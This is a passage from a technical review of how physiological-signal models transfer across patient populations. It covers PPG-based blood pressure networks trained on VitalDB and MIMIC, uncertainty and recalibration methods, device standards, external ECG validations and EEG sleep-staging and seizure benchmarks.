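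In the other direction, the MIMIC network does no better on VitalDB than a constant guess, and its error is 2.2 mmHg higher than that of a network trained on VitalDB. The raw errors can hide this, because the MIMIC network's error is slightly lower on VitalDB than on MIMIC. To avoid this problem, González, Hsieh and Chen (2023), in *A benchmark for machine-learning based non-invasive blood pressure estimation using photoplethysmogram*, recommend dividing each MAE by that of a naive guess. Dividing by the MAE of the median guess in the table gives the VitalDB network 0.85 on VitalDB and 1.15 on MIMIC, and the MIMIC network 0.87 on MIMIC and 1.00 on VitalDB. By this measure, neither network is useful in the other group.

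Training on both groups removes the problem without a trade-off. The combined network performs as well in each group as a network trained only on that group. The results don't show whether one relation between pulse and pressure works for both groups, or whether the pulse contains enough traces of its source, such as the effect of a monitor's filter, for the network to apply a different relation to each.

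The error of 20.29 mmHg is also sensitive to fairly small changes in procedure. Moulaeifard and colleagues trained another copy of the network on VitalDB under the AAMI rules, which use 1,293 patients for training instead of 1,158 and a different set of patients to choose the final version. Its error on the same new MIMIC patients was 17.64 mmHg. This difference of 2.7 mmHg is more than half of the 4.8 mmHg of error added by training on the wrong group.

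### Four outside datasets

The outside datasets come from the benchmark of González and colleagues. Two of them, Sensors and UCI, are from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC. Sensors has 1,195 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, and UCI has 10,793 records from the earlier MIMIC-II, without patient identities. BCG comes from a laboratory at Kansas State University and has 40 people. Their average age is 34, and 36 of them have no known heart condition. PPGBP has 218 patients from a hospital in Guilin, China, many with hypertension or diabetes. Each patient rested for ten minutes and had one cuff reading and three 2.1-second pulse recordings.

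| Tested on | Trained on VitalDB | Trained on MIMIC | Trained on both | Guess at the dataset's own mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 10.05 | 17.14 | 14.99 | 12.30 |
| PPGBP | 18.69 | 35.66 | 25.03 | 16.38 |
| Sensors | 18.45 | 35.66 | 21.15 | 17.61 |
| UCI | 25.05 | 40.60 | 24.73 | 17.62 |

Only one of the twelve network results beats the guess in the last column, which comes from González and colleagues. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because the guess relies on the new group's average pressure and the networks don't have that information. But a clinic could find its own average by measuring a few dozen patients with a cuff.

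These datasets also leave little room for improvement. González and colleagues trained eleven methods on them, keeping each person's recordings in the same split where the dataset identified people. The lowest errors were 15.60 mmHg on Sensors and 16.59 mmHg on UCI, which were 2.0 and 1.0 mmHg better than a naive guess. When they let segments from the same person into both training and test sets, some errors on UCI and BCG fell from over 90% of the naive guess's error to below 60%. This kind of leak is one reason to distrust very low published errors. Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG*, compared six studies and found that the lowest errors, around 2 mmHg, came from studies that did not report a split by patient.

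Adding MIMIC patients to the training data did not worsen results within PulseDB, but it increased the error on three of the four outside datasets by 2.7 to 6.3 mmHg. Moulaeifard and colleagues conclude that MIMIC, the usual training source for such models, may be a poor one. That may be right as practical advice, but it leaves open whether MIMIC's patients are the reason.

### How much the pressure range explains

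Moulaeifard and colleagues plotted the VitalDB network's error on five test sets (the MIMIC half and the four outside datasets) against the earth mover's distance (EMD) between each set's systolic pressures and those in training. They report a correlation and suggest that the mismatch in pressures may be a dominant factor. *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues, 2026) gives the EMD for the outside datasets as 6.0 mmHg for BCG, 12.5 for PPGBP, 16.0 for UCI and 18.8 for Sensors. For the last three, the EMD is within 0.1 mmHg of the difference in mean pressure, so it adds almost no information beyond that difference.

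Using about 8 mmHg as the distance for the MIMIC half, the correlation is roughly 0.6 across the five test sets, but it drops below 0.1 without the BCG dataset. It therefore depends on that one dataset of 40 mostly healthy people, who differ from those in the other test sets in many ways besides blood pressure.

A stricter check predicts each error from the pull towards the training average. The formula uses only each group's mean and standard deviation, plus the share of pressure variance that the pulse explains in VitalDB, about 0.27. The table compares these predictions with the measured errors of the single XResNet1d101 in the 2025 benchmark and the median errors of five XResNet1d50 networks that Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues trained on the same VitalDB patients from different random starts. The constant guess in this table is the VitalDB mean, 115.6 mmHg, for everyone. The constant-guess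 column and the predictions assume bell-shaped distributions, and neither appears in the papers.

| Tested on | Mean SBP ± SD | Constant guess | Predicted MAE | Measured, 2025 | Measured, 2026 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG | 121.0 ± 15.3 | 12.9 | 11.6 | 10.05 | 13.8 |
| PPGBP | 128.0 ± 20.5 | 19.3 | 15.5 | 18.69 | 19.5 |
| MIMIC half | 123.3 ± 23.0 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 20.29 | |
| UCI | 131.6 ± 21.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 25.05 | 19.4 |
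| Sensors | 134.4 ± 21.8 | 23.4 | 18.3 | 18.45 | 18.0 |

The predicted error in the UCI row should be 17.3 mmHg instead of 13.6. The earlier calculation used the standard deviation that González and colleagues list for UCI, 11.16, which is almost certainly a misprint. In the same paper, a constant guess on UCI has an MAE of 17.62, and the average error of a constant guess close to the mean can't exceed the standard deviation of the pressures. The corrected calculation uses 21.86, the standard deviation the paper gives for the errors of that constant guess. Guessing 115.6 for everyone would then give an error of about 21.9, compared with the earlier estimate of 16.7.

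After that correction, the unexplained error on UCI is smaller. The 2025 network is still 7.8 mmHg worse than predicted, but the median of the five later networks is only 2.1 mmHg worse. Much of the apparent excess error seems to come from the particular network or training run.

On Sensors, the pressure range accounts for 5.6 mmHg of the 5.8 mmHg rise over the home error of 12.70 mmHg. It accounts for 2.8 of 6.0 mmHg on PPGBP and 2.9 of 7.6 mmHg on the MIMIC half. The remaining 4.7 mmHg in the MIMIC intensive-care patients could reflect drugs that tighten the arteries, unstable circulation, stiffer arteries or a different monitor. The network's error on these patients is slightly larger than the error from guessing 115.6 mmHg every time, so some of what it learned from surgical pulses is misleading in intensive care.

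The pressure range doesn't explain the errors for diastolic pressure (DBP) on Sensors. Mean DBP in Sensors is only 2.4 mmHg above that in the training set, the smallest difference of the four datasets, so the pull towards the average should barely matter. Yet the median diastolic error of the five later networks rose from 7.9 mmHg on their own dataset to 14.5 on Sensors, where always guessing the mean would give an error of 8.3. The single 2025 network had an error of 8.6. Something else disturbs the estimates of at least some networks on Sensors, and errors that cancel may hide it in the systolic results.

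The pressure range matters, and for SBP it is probably the largest cause anyone has quantified. However, the evidence doesn't support treating it as the whole explanation.

### The MIMIC network on other MIMIC patients

The strangest result in the benchmark is the MIMIC-trained network's error of 35.66 mmHg on Sensors. Sensors comes from the same hospital, database and kind of ward as PulseDB's MIMIC half, and may include some of the same people. The average age is 57, against 61 in the MIMIC half, and 40% are women, against 46%. Mean SBP is 11 mmHg higher in Sensors, but guessing the MIMIC mean for everyone there would give an error of only about 19.6 mmHg, 16 mmHg lower than the network's.

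One bad training run probably isn't the cause, because the versions trained under the calibration-based and AAMI rules did about as badly, at 32.86 and 40.93.

Segment length alone can't explain the result. The network trained on ten-second segments and the Sensors segments last five seconds, but the VitalDB network had the same change of length and reached 18.45.

Preprocessing is a more plausible explanation. González and colleagues aligned the pulse signal with the pressure trace, cut both into five-second segments and discarded segments with implausible pressures, irregular peaks or heart rates outside 35 to 140 beats per minute. They then fitted a smooth curve through the low points of the pulse signal and subtracted it to remove the slow variation that comes with breathing. They did not rescale the signal. If the pulse signals in PulseDB have a different amplitude scale or retain more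 of the slow variation, the network receives inputs unlike those it was trained on.

The results across test sets also fit an explanation based on data processing. González and colleagues' pipeline processed all four outside datasets, and the MIMIC network's systolic error is worse than a guess on every one of them. On VitalDB, which shares PulseDB's processing, the same network's error is 14.87. The network is therefore more accurate on Korean surgical patients recorded with another manufacturer's monitor than on intensive-care patients from the hospital that supplied its training data. If differences between patients explained the errors, the opposite would be more likely.

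Two results fit a processing fault less well. The MIMIC network had the lowest diastolic error of any on BCG, 5.90 mmHg, so the processing doesn't spoil all of the network's estimates. Retraining with more weight on the pressures common in Sensors also reduced the systolic error there to 23.04, which we wouldn't expect if processing were the only problem. It is also unclear why the VitalDB network is so much less affected. A simple experiment could help, in which PulseDB's own MIMIC test patients are run through the other pipeline to see whether the error jumps from 15 to 35.

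If processing explains the difference, the outside results are weaker evidence against training on MIMIC than they seem. It would also be wrong to conclude from the table that models trained on surgical patients generalise better than those trained on intensive-care patients.

### Pulse shapes in intensive care and at rest

Weber-Boisvert, Gosselin and Sandberg (2023), in *Intensive care photoplethysmogram datasets and machine-learning for blood pressure estimation*, compared pulse signals from the UCI and PPGBP patients. They put both datasets through the same filter and measured 31 features of each pulse. Systolic pressures were similar in the two datasets, so the pull towards the average should play little part, which makes this study a useful complement to the comparisons above. Diastolic pressure was lower in UCI, at 64.3 mmHg against 71.8 in PPGBP.

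After adjustment for heart rate, 20 of the 31 features differed significantly according to the abstract (the results section counts 21). UCI has over 21,000 segments, so even small differences can be statistically significant, and the sizes of the differences are more informative. Pulses in UCI were more pointed, with widths about 0.4 standard deviations smaller at every height. The largest difference, one standard deviation, was in c/a, a ratio that describes the curvature just after the steepest part of the upstroke. Heart rates were also higher in UCI, where 28% of segments were above 90 beats per minute, compared with 8% in PPGBP.

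How the features relate to pressure matters more for a model. The eight features most strongly correlated with SBP in PPGBP had rank correlations above 0.40 in absolute value, but none of them reached 0.10 in UCI. The correlation for c/a changed sign, from −0.28 in PPGBP to 0.24 in UCI, so the same change in pulse shape goes with lower pressure in one group and higher pressure in the other. This is some of the most direct evidence of concept shift in the pulse literature.

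Weber-Boisvert and colleagues then trained a support vector regression, an older machine-learning method, on the features from each dataset. They weighted the patients so that all pressure levels counted equally. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of variance in pressure that the estimates explain, which is 0 for a model that always guesses the mean.

| Trained on | Tested on | $R^2$ | MAE, mmHg |
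|---|---|---|---|
| PPGBP | PPGBP | 0.63 | 13.96 |
| PPGBP | UCI | −0.07 | 21.03 |
| UCI | UCI | 0.31 | 16.66 |
| UCI | PPGBP | 0.12 | 16.68 |

The paper describes this as a practically complete loss of predictive power. That is fair for the model trained on PPGBP, whose estimates on UCI had a correlation of only 0.09 with the true pressures. The model trained on UCI did better. Its estimates on PPGBP had a correlation of 0.45, slightly above its 0.42 on UCI. It still ranked patients about as well as before, but its estimates clustered too tightly around the mean, with a standard deviation of under 6 mmHg. Rescaling them might recover some of the loss.

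Drugs are one possible cause. Earlier work found that drugs that widen or narrow blood vessels can change two of these curvature ratios independently, and the two ratios are correlated in PPGBP but not in UCI. A subgroup of patients may be responsible. In UCI, 35% of pulses had an unusual order of curvature peaks, compared with 5% in PPGBP, and their average SBP was 10.7 mmHg lower than that of pulses with the usual order. But UCI has no information on age, drugs or illness, and the two datasets used different sensors. The cleaning rules also rejected 55% of UCI segments and 19% of PPGBP segments. The comparison shows that the relation between pulse and pressure differs between the two datasets, but not why.

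### Outside hospital

Most users of cuffless blood pressure devices will be neither surgical nor intensive-care patients, and there is much less evidence about them. In the benchmark, the BCG volunteers are the closest to healthy people at home. The VitalDB network's error of 10.05 on them is the lowest outside result, and lower than the 11.42 that González and colleagues got from their best method trained on BCG itself. But the volunteers' pressures vary little, so the constant guess also does well. The five later networks had a median error of 13.8 on this group. The estimate is uncertain because there are few volunteers. Both teams calculated their statistical uncertainty by resampling BCG's 3,063 segments as if they were independent, although each volunteer contributed 77 on average.

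Potail and colleagues cite a study of people in daily life that used Aurora-BP, a dataset of more than 1,000 participants who wore wrist sensors and a cuff for 24 hours. The average error was about 14 mmHg for SBP and 10 for DBP, both day and night. Hospital-trained networks have close to the same error on new hospital patients. But movement, the wrist sensors and the use of cuff readings as the reference also contribute to the Aurora-BP errors, so we can't tell how much comes from the change of patients.

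*Accuracy of non-invasive cuffless blood pressure in the intensive care unit* tested a general model that estimates blood pressure from the time between heartbeat and pulse, measured with chest sensors. The model was inaccurate in critically ill patients and failed to detect clinically important situations. Models fitted to each patient, which also used more of the ECG and pulse signals, did significantly better.

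### Uncertainty estimates in new patients

A model that gave wide error margins in unfamiliar patients would be safer than one that gave narrow margins around wrong values. Harris, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models*, give the example of a clinician who starts a drug when a measurement exceeds a limit. If a 95% interval contains the true value only 80% of the time, the clinician will be too sure of the decision and will misjudge its risks.

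Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues tested whether networks trained on VitalDB can provide such margins for the four outside datasets. In one version, the network outputs a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ along with its estimate $\mu(x)$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\,\sigma^2(x)}$$

The second term is large when an error is big compared with the predicted variance, and the first term keeps the network from predicting a huge variance for every input. The variance represents the uncertainty that remains even for a well-trained network because the pulse signal does not fully determine blood pressure.

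On new VitalDB patients, the networks' median predicted uncertainty for SBP was 10.92 mmHg (as a standard deviation) and the MAE was 12.83. On PPGBP, the uncertainty rose 15% to 12.58, while the MAE rose 51% to 19.33. The networks were already overconfident on VitalDB, because a standard deviation of 10.92 implies an MAE of only about 8.7 if errors follow a bell curve. On PPGBP, the implied MAE is 10.0, roughly half the actual one.

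Some of this failure comes from how the network estimates variance. It learns the variance from the training patients, among whom high and low errors cancel. If a new group has higher pressures but the same pulse shapes at each pressure (label shift), nothing in an individual pulse indicates that the whole group's estimates will be too low. A variance computed from the pulse can therefore respond to unusual signals but can't properly account for label shift.

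**Dropout** adds a second estimate of uncertainty, this one about the network itself. It switches off a random share of the network's internal values, and repeating the prediction many times with different values switched off gives a spread. For networks trained on squared error with 4% dropout, the spread alone was far too small to reflect the error. It was 1.05 mmHg on data from the training source and 1.26 mmHg on UCI, where the MAE was 21 mmHg. Combining 40% dropout with the variance output brought the estimated uncertainty closer to the error. It was 12.86 mmHg on data from the training source, where the error was 12.33 mmHg, and 14.82 mmHg on PPGBP, where the error was 17.09 mmHg. On UCI, however, 40% dropout raised the error from 19.8 to 21.2 mmHg.

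**Ensembles** average the estimates of five networks trained from different random starts and use the networks' disagreement to measure uncertainty. For networks with a variance output, disagreement rose from 3.96 mmHg on data from the same source as the training set to 10.69 on PPGBP, by far the clearest warning from any method. The average was also more accurate than the typical single network, with an MAE of 16.8 on PPGBP. On UCI, an ensemble trained on squared error had an MAE of 18.8, the best result there. Despite these useful gains, the ensemble was still less accurate on both datasets than predicting the group's mean blood pressure for every patient.

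**Recalibration** corrects the predicted error margins without changing the estimates, using patients held back from training, in this case 45 from VitalDB. The simplest method, temperature scaling, multiplies every variance by one number. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve from predicted variance to actual squared error. Conformal prediction uses the errors on the held-back patients to set intervals wide enough to contain a chosen share of true values, such as 95%. This coverage is guaranteed only if the new patients are exchangeable with the held-back ones, as if drawn from the same pool, and patients from another hospital generally aren't.

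Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues compared the methods using the Winkler score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty when the true pressure falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval the penalty is 40 times the distance between the true pressure and the interval, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. For squared-error networks with 4% dropout, the score on UCI was 825 before recalibration and 174 after conformal prediction. The same method scored 81 on surgical patients. Recalibration on surgical patients therefore brought the UCI score most of the way down to the surgical score, but it was still about twice as high.

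After recalibration, the best combination of methods for each dataset gave the following results, where the score averages 68% and 95% intervals.

| | Best score after recalibration |
|---|---|
| New VitalDB patients | 62.2 |
| BCG | 58.1 |
| PPGBP | 89.1 |
| Sensors | 97.5 |
| UCI | 106.4 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a hospital would have to choose its method before knowing which one works best on its own patients. The choice matters because, on PPGBP, conformal prediction and temperature scaling sometimes made the intervals of squared-error ensembles substantially worse. Based on these results, a sensible default is an ensemble with a variance output and recalibration, plus a check against cuff or catheter readings in the new hospital.

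### What device standards require

Standards for blood pressure devices already specify who must be tested. AAMI, the European Society of Hypertension and the International Organization for Standardization agreed on ISO 81060-2, which covers devices that take intermittent readings. Its general test requires at least 85 people, at least 30% of them men and at least 30% women. At least 5% of the reference systolic readings must be 100 mmHg or lower, at least 20% must be 140 or higher, and at least 5% must be 160 or higher. Similar quotas apply to diastolic pressure. The device's mean error must be within 5 mmHg, and the standard deviation of its errors must be no more than 8 mmHg.

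Applying the range quotas would reveal some of the problems described above. If pressures in VitalDB follow a bell curve, about 10% of them reach 140 mmHg and 1% reach 160, so a sample with VitalDB's pressures would not qualify. The MIMIC half would only just qualify. In a group with as many high pressures as Sensors, the pull towards the VitalDB average would by itself produce a mean error of about −13.7 mmHg, far outside the limit.

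The limit on the spread of errors is even harder to meet. Given how much blood pressure varies in VitalDB, the pulse would have to explain about 82% of the variance for errors to have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, but it explains about 27%. A model that uses only the pulse is unlikely to close that gap, whichever patients it is trained on.

The rule on sex does not ensure that a device is accurate in both men and women, because the accuracy limits apply to the whole test group. Suppose a device is right on average in men but reads 10 mmHg too high in women. In a test group with 30% women, its mean error is 3 mmHg, and it can pass if its other errors are small.

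The IEEE 1708 standard grades wearable cuffless devices by MAE. Moulaeifard and colleagues note that an MAE above 7 mmHg is graded D, unsuitable for clinical use. Every systolic result in their benchmark is above 7 mmHg, including those on patients already in the training set. They add that a substantial share of individual estimates is accurate enough for grades A or B. Identifying these estimates in advance would be valuable, and is close to what the uncertainty methods are meant to do.

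Potail and colleagues describe a dispute over whether cuff standards suit cuffless devices. Many of these devices first need a cuff reading from the user, and a device that takes such readings often enough can look accurate while adding little information beyond them. A newer standard, ISO 81060-3, covers continuous monitors but does not assess errors caused by movement. The European Society of Hypertension recommends tailoring tests to what a device does and how it is calibrated. González and colleagues add that the standards were designed to check finished devices, not to compare algorithms that learn from data. A manufacturer can meet the quotas for sex and pressure with volunteers from a single clinic, and the pooled result would not show how the model performs on patients unlike those in its training set.

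## ECG and EEG models tested at other hospitals

Testing an ECG or EEG classifier at a new hospital usually produces one score, even though the patients, the recorders and the people who wrote the diagnoses have all changed. In PulseDB, a network trained on the new group showed how well a model could do on that group. Most hospital tests have no such reference. Scores sometimes rise at the new hospital.

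### Hidden data in the PhysioNet challenges

In the yearly PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, teams submit programs and the organisers run them on recordings the teams never see. The 2020 task was to find any of 27 diagnoses in a 12-lead ECG. *A Cross-Stage Partial Network and a Cross-Attention-Based Transformer* lists the six public training databases, which hold 43,101 recordings. About half come from Germany, about a quarter from China and about a quarter from the US state of Georgia. The contest also used a database whose origin the organisers kept secret.

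*Potential of Rule-Based Methods and Deep Learning Architectures for ECG Diagnostics* describes a network that scored 0.426 on the hidden validation recordings and 0.298 on the full test set. A perfect program scores 1, and one that calls every ECG normal scores 0. The test result put the team 12th out of 41, so even a fairly good entry lost 30% of its score. If the team chose its network by the validation score, that score may have been too high, which would explain some of the drop. The rest combines the effects of unfamiliar patients, unfamiliar machines and local habits of diagnosis, which can't be separated using a single score over 27 diagnoses.

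The 2021 contest was more informative because it tested each program on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. *Automatic Multi-Label ECG Classification with Category Imbalance and Cost-Sensitive Thresholding* reports that the hidden test set had four parts. Two came from Chinese and Georgia sources that had also supplied training data, and the other two were an undisclosed American dataset and one from the University of Michigan. In the Michigan data, however, equipment and diagnoses differed along with the patients.

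Testing models at other hospitals matters because age and diagnosis are often correlated in public ECG data. Kolhar and Kazi (2026), in *ABMA*, trained a network to tell three rhythms apart in recordings from Chinese hospitals. The patients' mean age was 33 for sinus arrhythmia (a usually harmless variation in heart rate), 63 for atrial fibrillation and 72 for ventricular tachycardia (a dangerous fast rhythm from the lower chambers). The network was right 95% of the time on held-out patients from the same database. It was not given their ages, but it could have used signs of age in the ECG to guess the rhythm, and testing it on more patients from that database can't show whether it did.

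### Low ejection fraction at several health systems

Ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Doctors measure it with an ultrasound scan of the heart, and 40% or less usually counts as low. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a finished commercial model could detect low ejection fraction from the ECG at four US health systems. The study used patients who had an ECG and an ultrasound scan within 30 days of each other. Some of its authors work for Anumana, which sells the model.

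Innolitics, a consultancy that reproduces summaries of US device clearances, gives figures that match this test. The study it describes started with 16,000 patient records, of which 2,040 failed quality checks. In the remaining 13,960 patients, sensitivity was 84.5% and specificity 83.6%, both above the required 80%. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.92 both in development and at the four systems, so the model's performance does not seem to have dropped.

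One likely reason is that the label is an ultrasound measurement, which depends less on local practice than a cardiologist's written diagnosis does. But because the figures are pooled, an easier patient mix at one site could have offset the effect of a machine less like those used in training at another.

Only 30.5% of the model's alarms were correct. Given its sensitivity and specificity, this implies that about 7.8% of the patients had a low ejection fraction. If the share were 2%, as it might be in general screening, only about 10% of alarms would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Specificity could well be higher in general screening, though, because everyone in the test had a scan, and doctors tend to order scans for people they already suspect of having heart problems.

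Other validations of such models found similar accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a 2026 meta-analysis, combines five of them, with 101,875 patients in all. The smallest had 100 patients and six cases. Its model classified everyone correctly, but six successes out of six are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 54%. The other four are by teams led by Carter, König, Lee and Thambiraj. (This Lee study is unrelated to VitalDB.)

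The last column of the table is a rough estimate that does not come from the meta-analysis. If a model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in people with and without the condition, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z(\text{sensitivity}) + z(\text{specificity})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point and $z$ is its inverse.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Implied AUROC |
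|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Lee | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Thambiraj | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| König | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Most of the difference between Thambiraj's specificity of 0.65 and Carter's 0.84 comes from Thambiraj's lower alarm threshold, as the meta-analysis also suggests. On this estimate, the four studies differ by only 0.04 in AUROC. Some of the studies also define the condition differently, counting an ejection fraction below 50% as low.

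König's European cohort has the lowest implied AUROC and the highest prevalence, 15.6%. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus, 2026) reports that the model did worse in this cohort in patients with a fast heart rate, atrial fibrillation or a wide QRS complex. A larger share of such patients or the change of machines could explain its lower AUROC.

In *Translating Deep Learning to Clinical Practice*, Hakim, Lee and colleagues tested their own model for low ejection fraction on an independent cohort. Sensitivity was 85.8% and specificity was 83.0%, with consistent results across demographic groups. A moderate change in the age or sex mix of patients alone is therefore less likely to reduce this model's performance much.

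Results for other heart diseases vary more. Shaulian and colleagues cite a model for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. Its AUROC was 0.96 in the original study and 0.92 in cohorts from Bern, Oxford and Seoul. A model for cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein stiffens the heart, had an AUROC of 0.84 in a later validation. It did worse in Hispanic patients and in those with a thickened left ventricle or left bundle branch block, a conduction fault.

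### An exercise test that worked better elsewhere

In *Enhancing the diagnosis of functionally relevant coronary artery disease with machine learning*, Bock, Walter and colleagues (2024) built a model called CARPE to detect narrowed coronary arteries that leave the heart short of blood under stress. They used data from 3,522 patients referred to University Hospital Basel for a scan of blood flow in the heart muscle. They diagnosed each patient from the scan and, in some patients, refined the diagnosis with X-ray imaging of the arteries.

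CARPE's network takes short stretches of ECG from before, during and after a stress test, along with eight clinical facts, including age, sex, blood pressure and any earlier coronary disease. Bock and colleagues also trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees) on the eight facts alone. They tested both models on later patients from Basel and on 916 patients from two Israeli medical centres.

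| | Basel, later patients | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age, years | 68 | 55 |
| Aged 70 or over | 48% | 9% |
| Have the disease | 28% | 7.5% |
| Kind of stress | Bicycle, or drugs if needed | Treadmill |
| AUROC, network with ECG | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| AUROC, random forest without ECG | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The network did better with new patients, a different exercise machine and another manufacturer's recorder. Bock and colleagues attribute its advantage over the random forest in Israel to the ECG, which they consider a robust input across populations. That may explain the network's advantage, but it doesn't explain why both models improved.

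A shift can make a classification task easier by making the patients within each group more alike. If scores follow bell curves,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the mean scores of people with and without the disease, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the spreads within the two groups. Suppose the gap between the means stays the same and both spreads shrink by a third. AUROC then rises from 0.71 to 0.80, although the model is no better at responding to the disease.

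Something like this probably happened. The Israeli data exclude patients with a pacemaker, atrial fibrillation or a QRS complex of 120 ms or more. In König's cohort, the ejection-fraction model performed poorly on ECGs with features including atrial fibrillation and a wide QRS. Younger patients are also less likely to have old heart damage that distorts the ECG whether or not their arteries are narrowed now.

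The Basel data support this explanation. The network's AUROC was 0.78 among Basel patients under 65 and 0.79 among those who managed the exercise without drugs. Most of the gap between Basel and Israel therefore disappears when the Basel patients are closer in age and fitness to those in Israel. The random forest also supports this explanation, because its AUROC rose by 0.05 even though it doesn't use the ECG.

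The random forest also shows how a shift in age can harm a model's performance. It had learned to rate patients over 70 as higher risk than those under 70. That rule was useful in Basel, but in Israel nine in ten patients are on the same side of 70. The forest's AUROC fell furthest below the network's, by 0.10, among Israeli patients aged 26 to 49.

Chance may also account for part of the rise, because only about 69 of the Israeli patients had the disease. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.74 to 0.86 for the network's AUROC there, and 0.01 to 0.17 for the rise from Basel. Bock and colleagues report a much smaller uncertainty of 0.01, but they calculated it by repeatedly drawing 80% of the predictions pooled from five versions of the network, which understates how much the result could change with another sample of patients.

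The results of the same test would look different on other measures. One is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold varies. A random classifier's score on this measure is about equal to the prevalence of the disease. The network's score of 0.28 in Israel is nearly four times the chance level there, but the same score would be about chance level in Basel, where 28% of patients have the disease.

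The network's probabilities would also need correcting. According to European guidelines, further imaging is most beneficial when the probability of disease is above 15%. If the cohorts differed only in prevalence, a score that correctly indicated a 15% risk in Basel would correspond to a risk of about 3.5% in Israel. A clinic using the uncorrected score would scan many people unnecessarily, despite the better AUROC. Bock and colleagues recommend recalibrating the random forest and the model that combines their predictions with a cardiologist's before use in a new setting.

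A much larger change in age had mixed effects in another study. HealthDay's *AI can accurately detect left ventricular dysfunction from electrocardiograms* describes a model that researchers at Wake Forest University developed on 165,243 patients and tested on 42,880 children. AUROC for a low ejection fraction was 0.90 in development and 0.92 in the children. It fell from 0.81 to 0.76 for a mildly reduced ejection fraction, and from 0.80 to 0.73 for heart failure with a normal ejection fraction. The patients and recorders were the same for all three conditions, so how well the model transfers to children depends on the condition. One possible reason is that a very weak heart stands out more clearly when most other hearts are young and healthy, while the milder conditions look different in children or have different causes.

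### Sleep staging across fifteen cohorts

*NeuroAtlas* (Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison for EEG. Its sleep data cover about 15,800 patients in 15 cohorts, with recordings made in laboratories and at home. One cohort includes children, another consists of older men, and several include people with sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep.

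Kontras and colleagues compared foundation models, which are networks already trained on large amounts of unlabelled data, with networks trained specifically to recognise sleep stages. They froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on its output. To measure transfer, they trained this classifier on all cohorts but one and tested it on the one left out.

They measured agreement with human scorers by Cohen's kappa,

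$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of 30-second stretches on which model and scorer agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 80% of stretches and chance would give 30%, kappa is 0.71.

When the classifier was trained on patients from the cohort it was tested on, the best kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across cohorts. Without labels from the test cohort, kappa fell by 0.35 for the foundation model REVE and by 0.31 for NeuroLM, another foundation model. REVE therefore lost at least 40% of its agreement beyond chance. The networks built for sleep staging lost least, but they had the advantage of earlier training on thousands of labelled nights from a large American sleep study that is one of the 15 cohorts.

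The transfer test doesn't separate the effects of age or illness from those of equipment, but two side analyses provide some evidence. Kontras and colleagues split some cohorts into subsets and trained a separate classifier for each. Kappa could differ widely between subsets from different recording sites, whereas patients with sleep disorders or other illnesses were not consistently harder to score than healthy people. Illness alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the large losses. However, these analyses don't test whether a classifier trained on one group would fail on the other.

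Kappa also depends on the human scorers. Where several experts had scored the same night, the model agreed better with their consensus than with individual experts. A hospital that relies on one scorer may therefore record a lower kappa for the same model and the same sleepers. Age can also lower kappa, because older people spend more of the night in N1, the lightest stage of sleep and one of the stages that models most often get wrong.

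### Brain age and seizures

Kontras and colleagues also trained models to estimate a person's age from sleep EEG. Because age is the label here, a difference in age between cohorts is a label shift, and predictions should be pulled strongly towards the average age in the training data. When the training data came only from other cohorts, the median error rose by 3.2 to 13.9 years, depending on the cohort. Only 3 of 42 combinations of model and cohort were more accurate than predicting the new cohort's mean age for everyone, and any hospital knows that mean.

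As with blood pressure, the raw errors in predicting age depend on how much age varies within each cohort. When models were trained and tested on the cohort of older men, the best foundation model had an average error of 3.7 years, compared with 4.6 years for guessing the mean age. In the cohort that includes children, the best foundation model had a larger error, 7.7 years, but it had learned far more about age, since guessing the mean gave an error of 16.4 years.

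Seizure detection has been tested across a very wide age range. The score in the next table is the share of seizures a model detects, averaged over false-alarm limits from 0.1 to 100 an hour. Each figure is an average over the six models that Kontras and colleagues tested both ways, calculated from their results.

| Test cohort | Patients | Trained on same cohort | Trained on other cohorts | Share kept |
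|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | Newborns | 0.42 | 0.20 | 48% |
| CHB-MIT | Children | 0.37 | 0.23 | 61% |
| Siena | Adults | 0.54 | 0.24 | 45% |
| SeizeIT1 | Adults | 0.64 | 0.50 | 77% |

The score after transfer is lowest for newborns. Their age is a plausible cause, because a newborn's EEG looks very different from an adult's. NeuroLM's results fit this explanation well. The model scored 0.49 on newborns after training on other newborns but only 0.08 after training on the other six cohorts, so the problem was a mismatch with the training data and not just the difficulty of detecting seizures in newborns.

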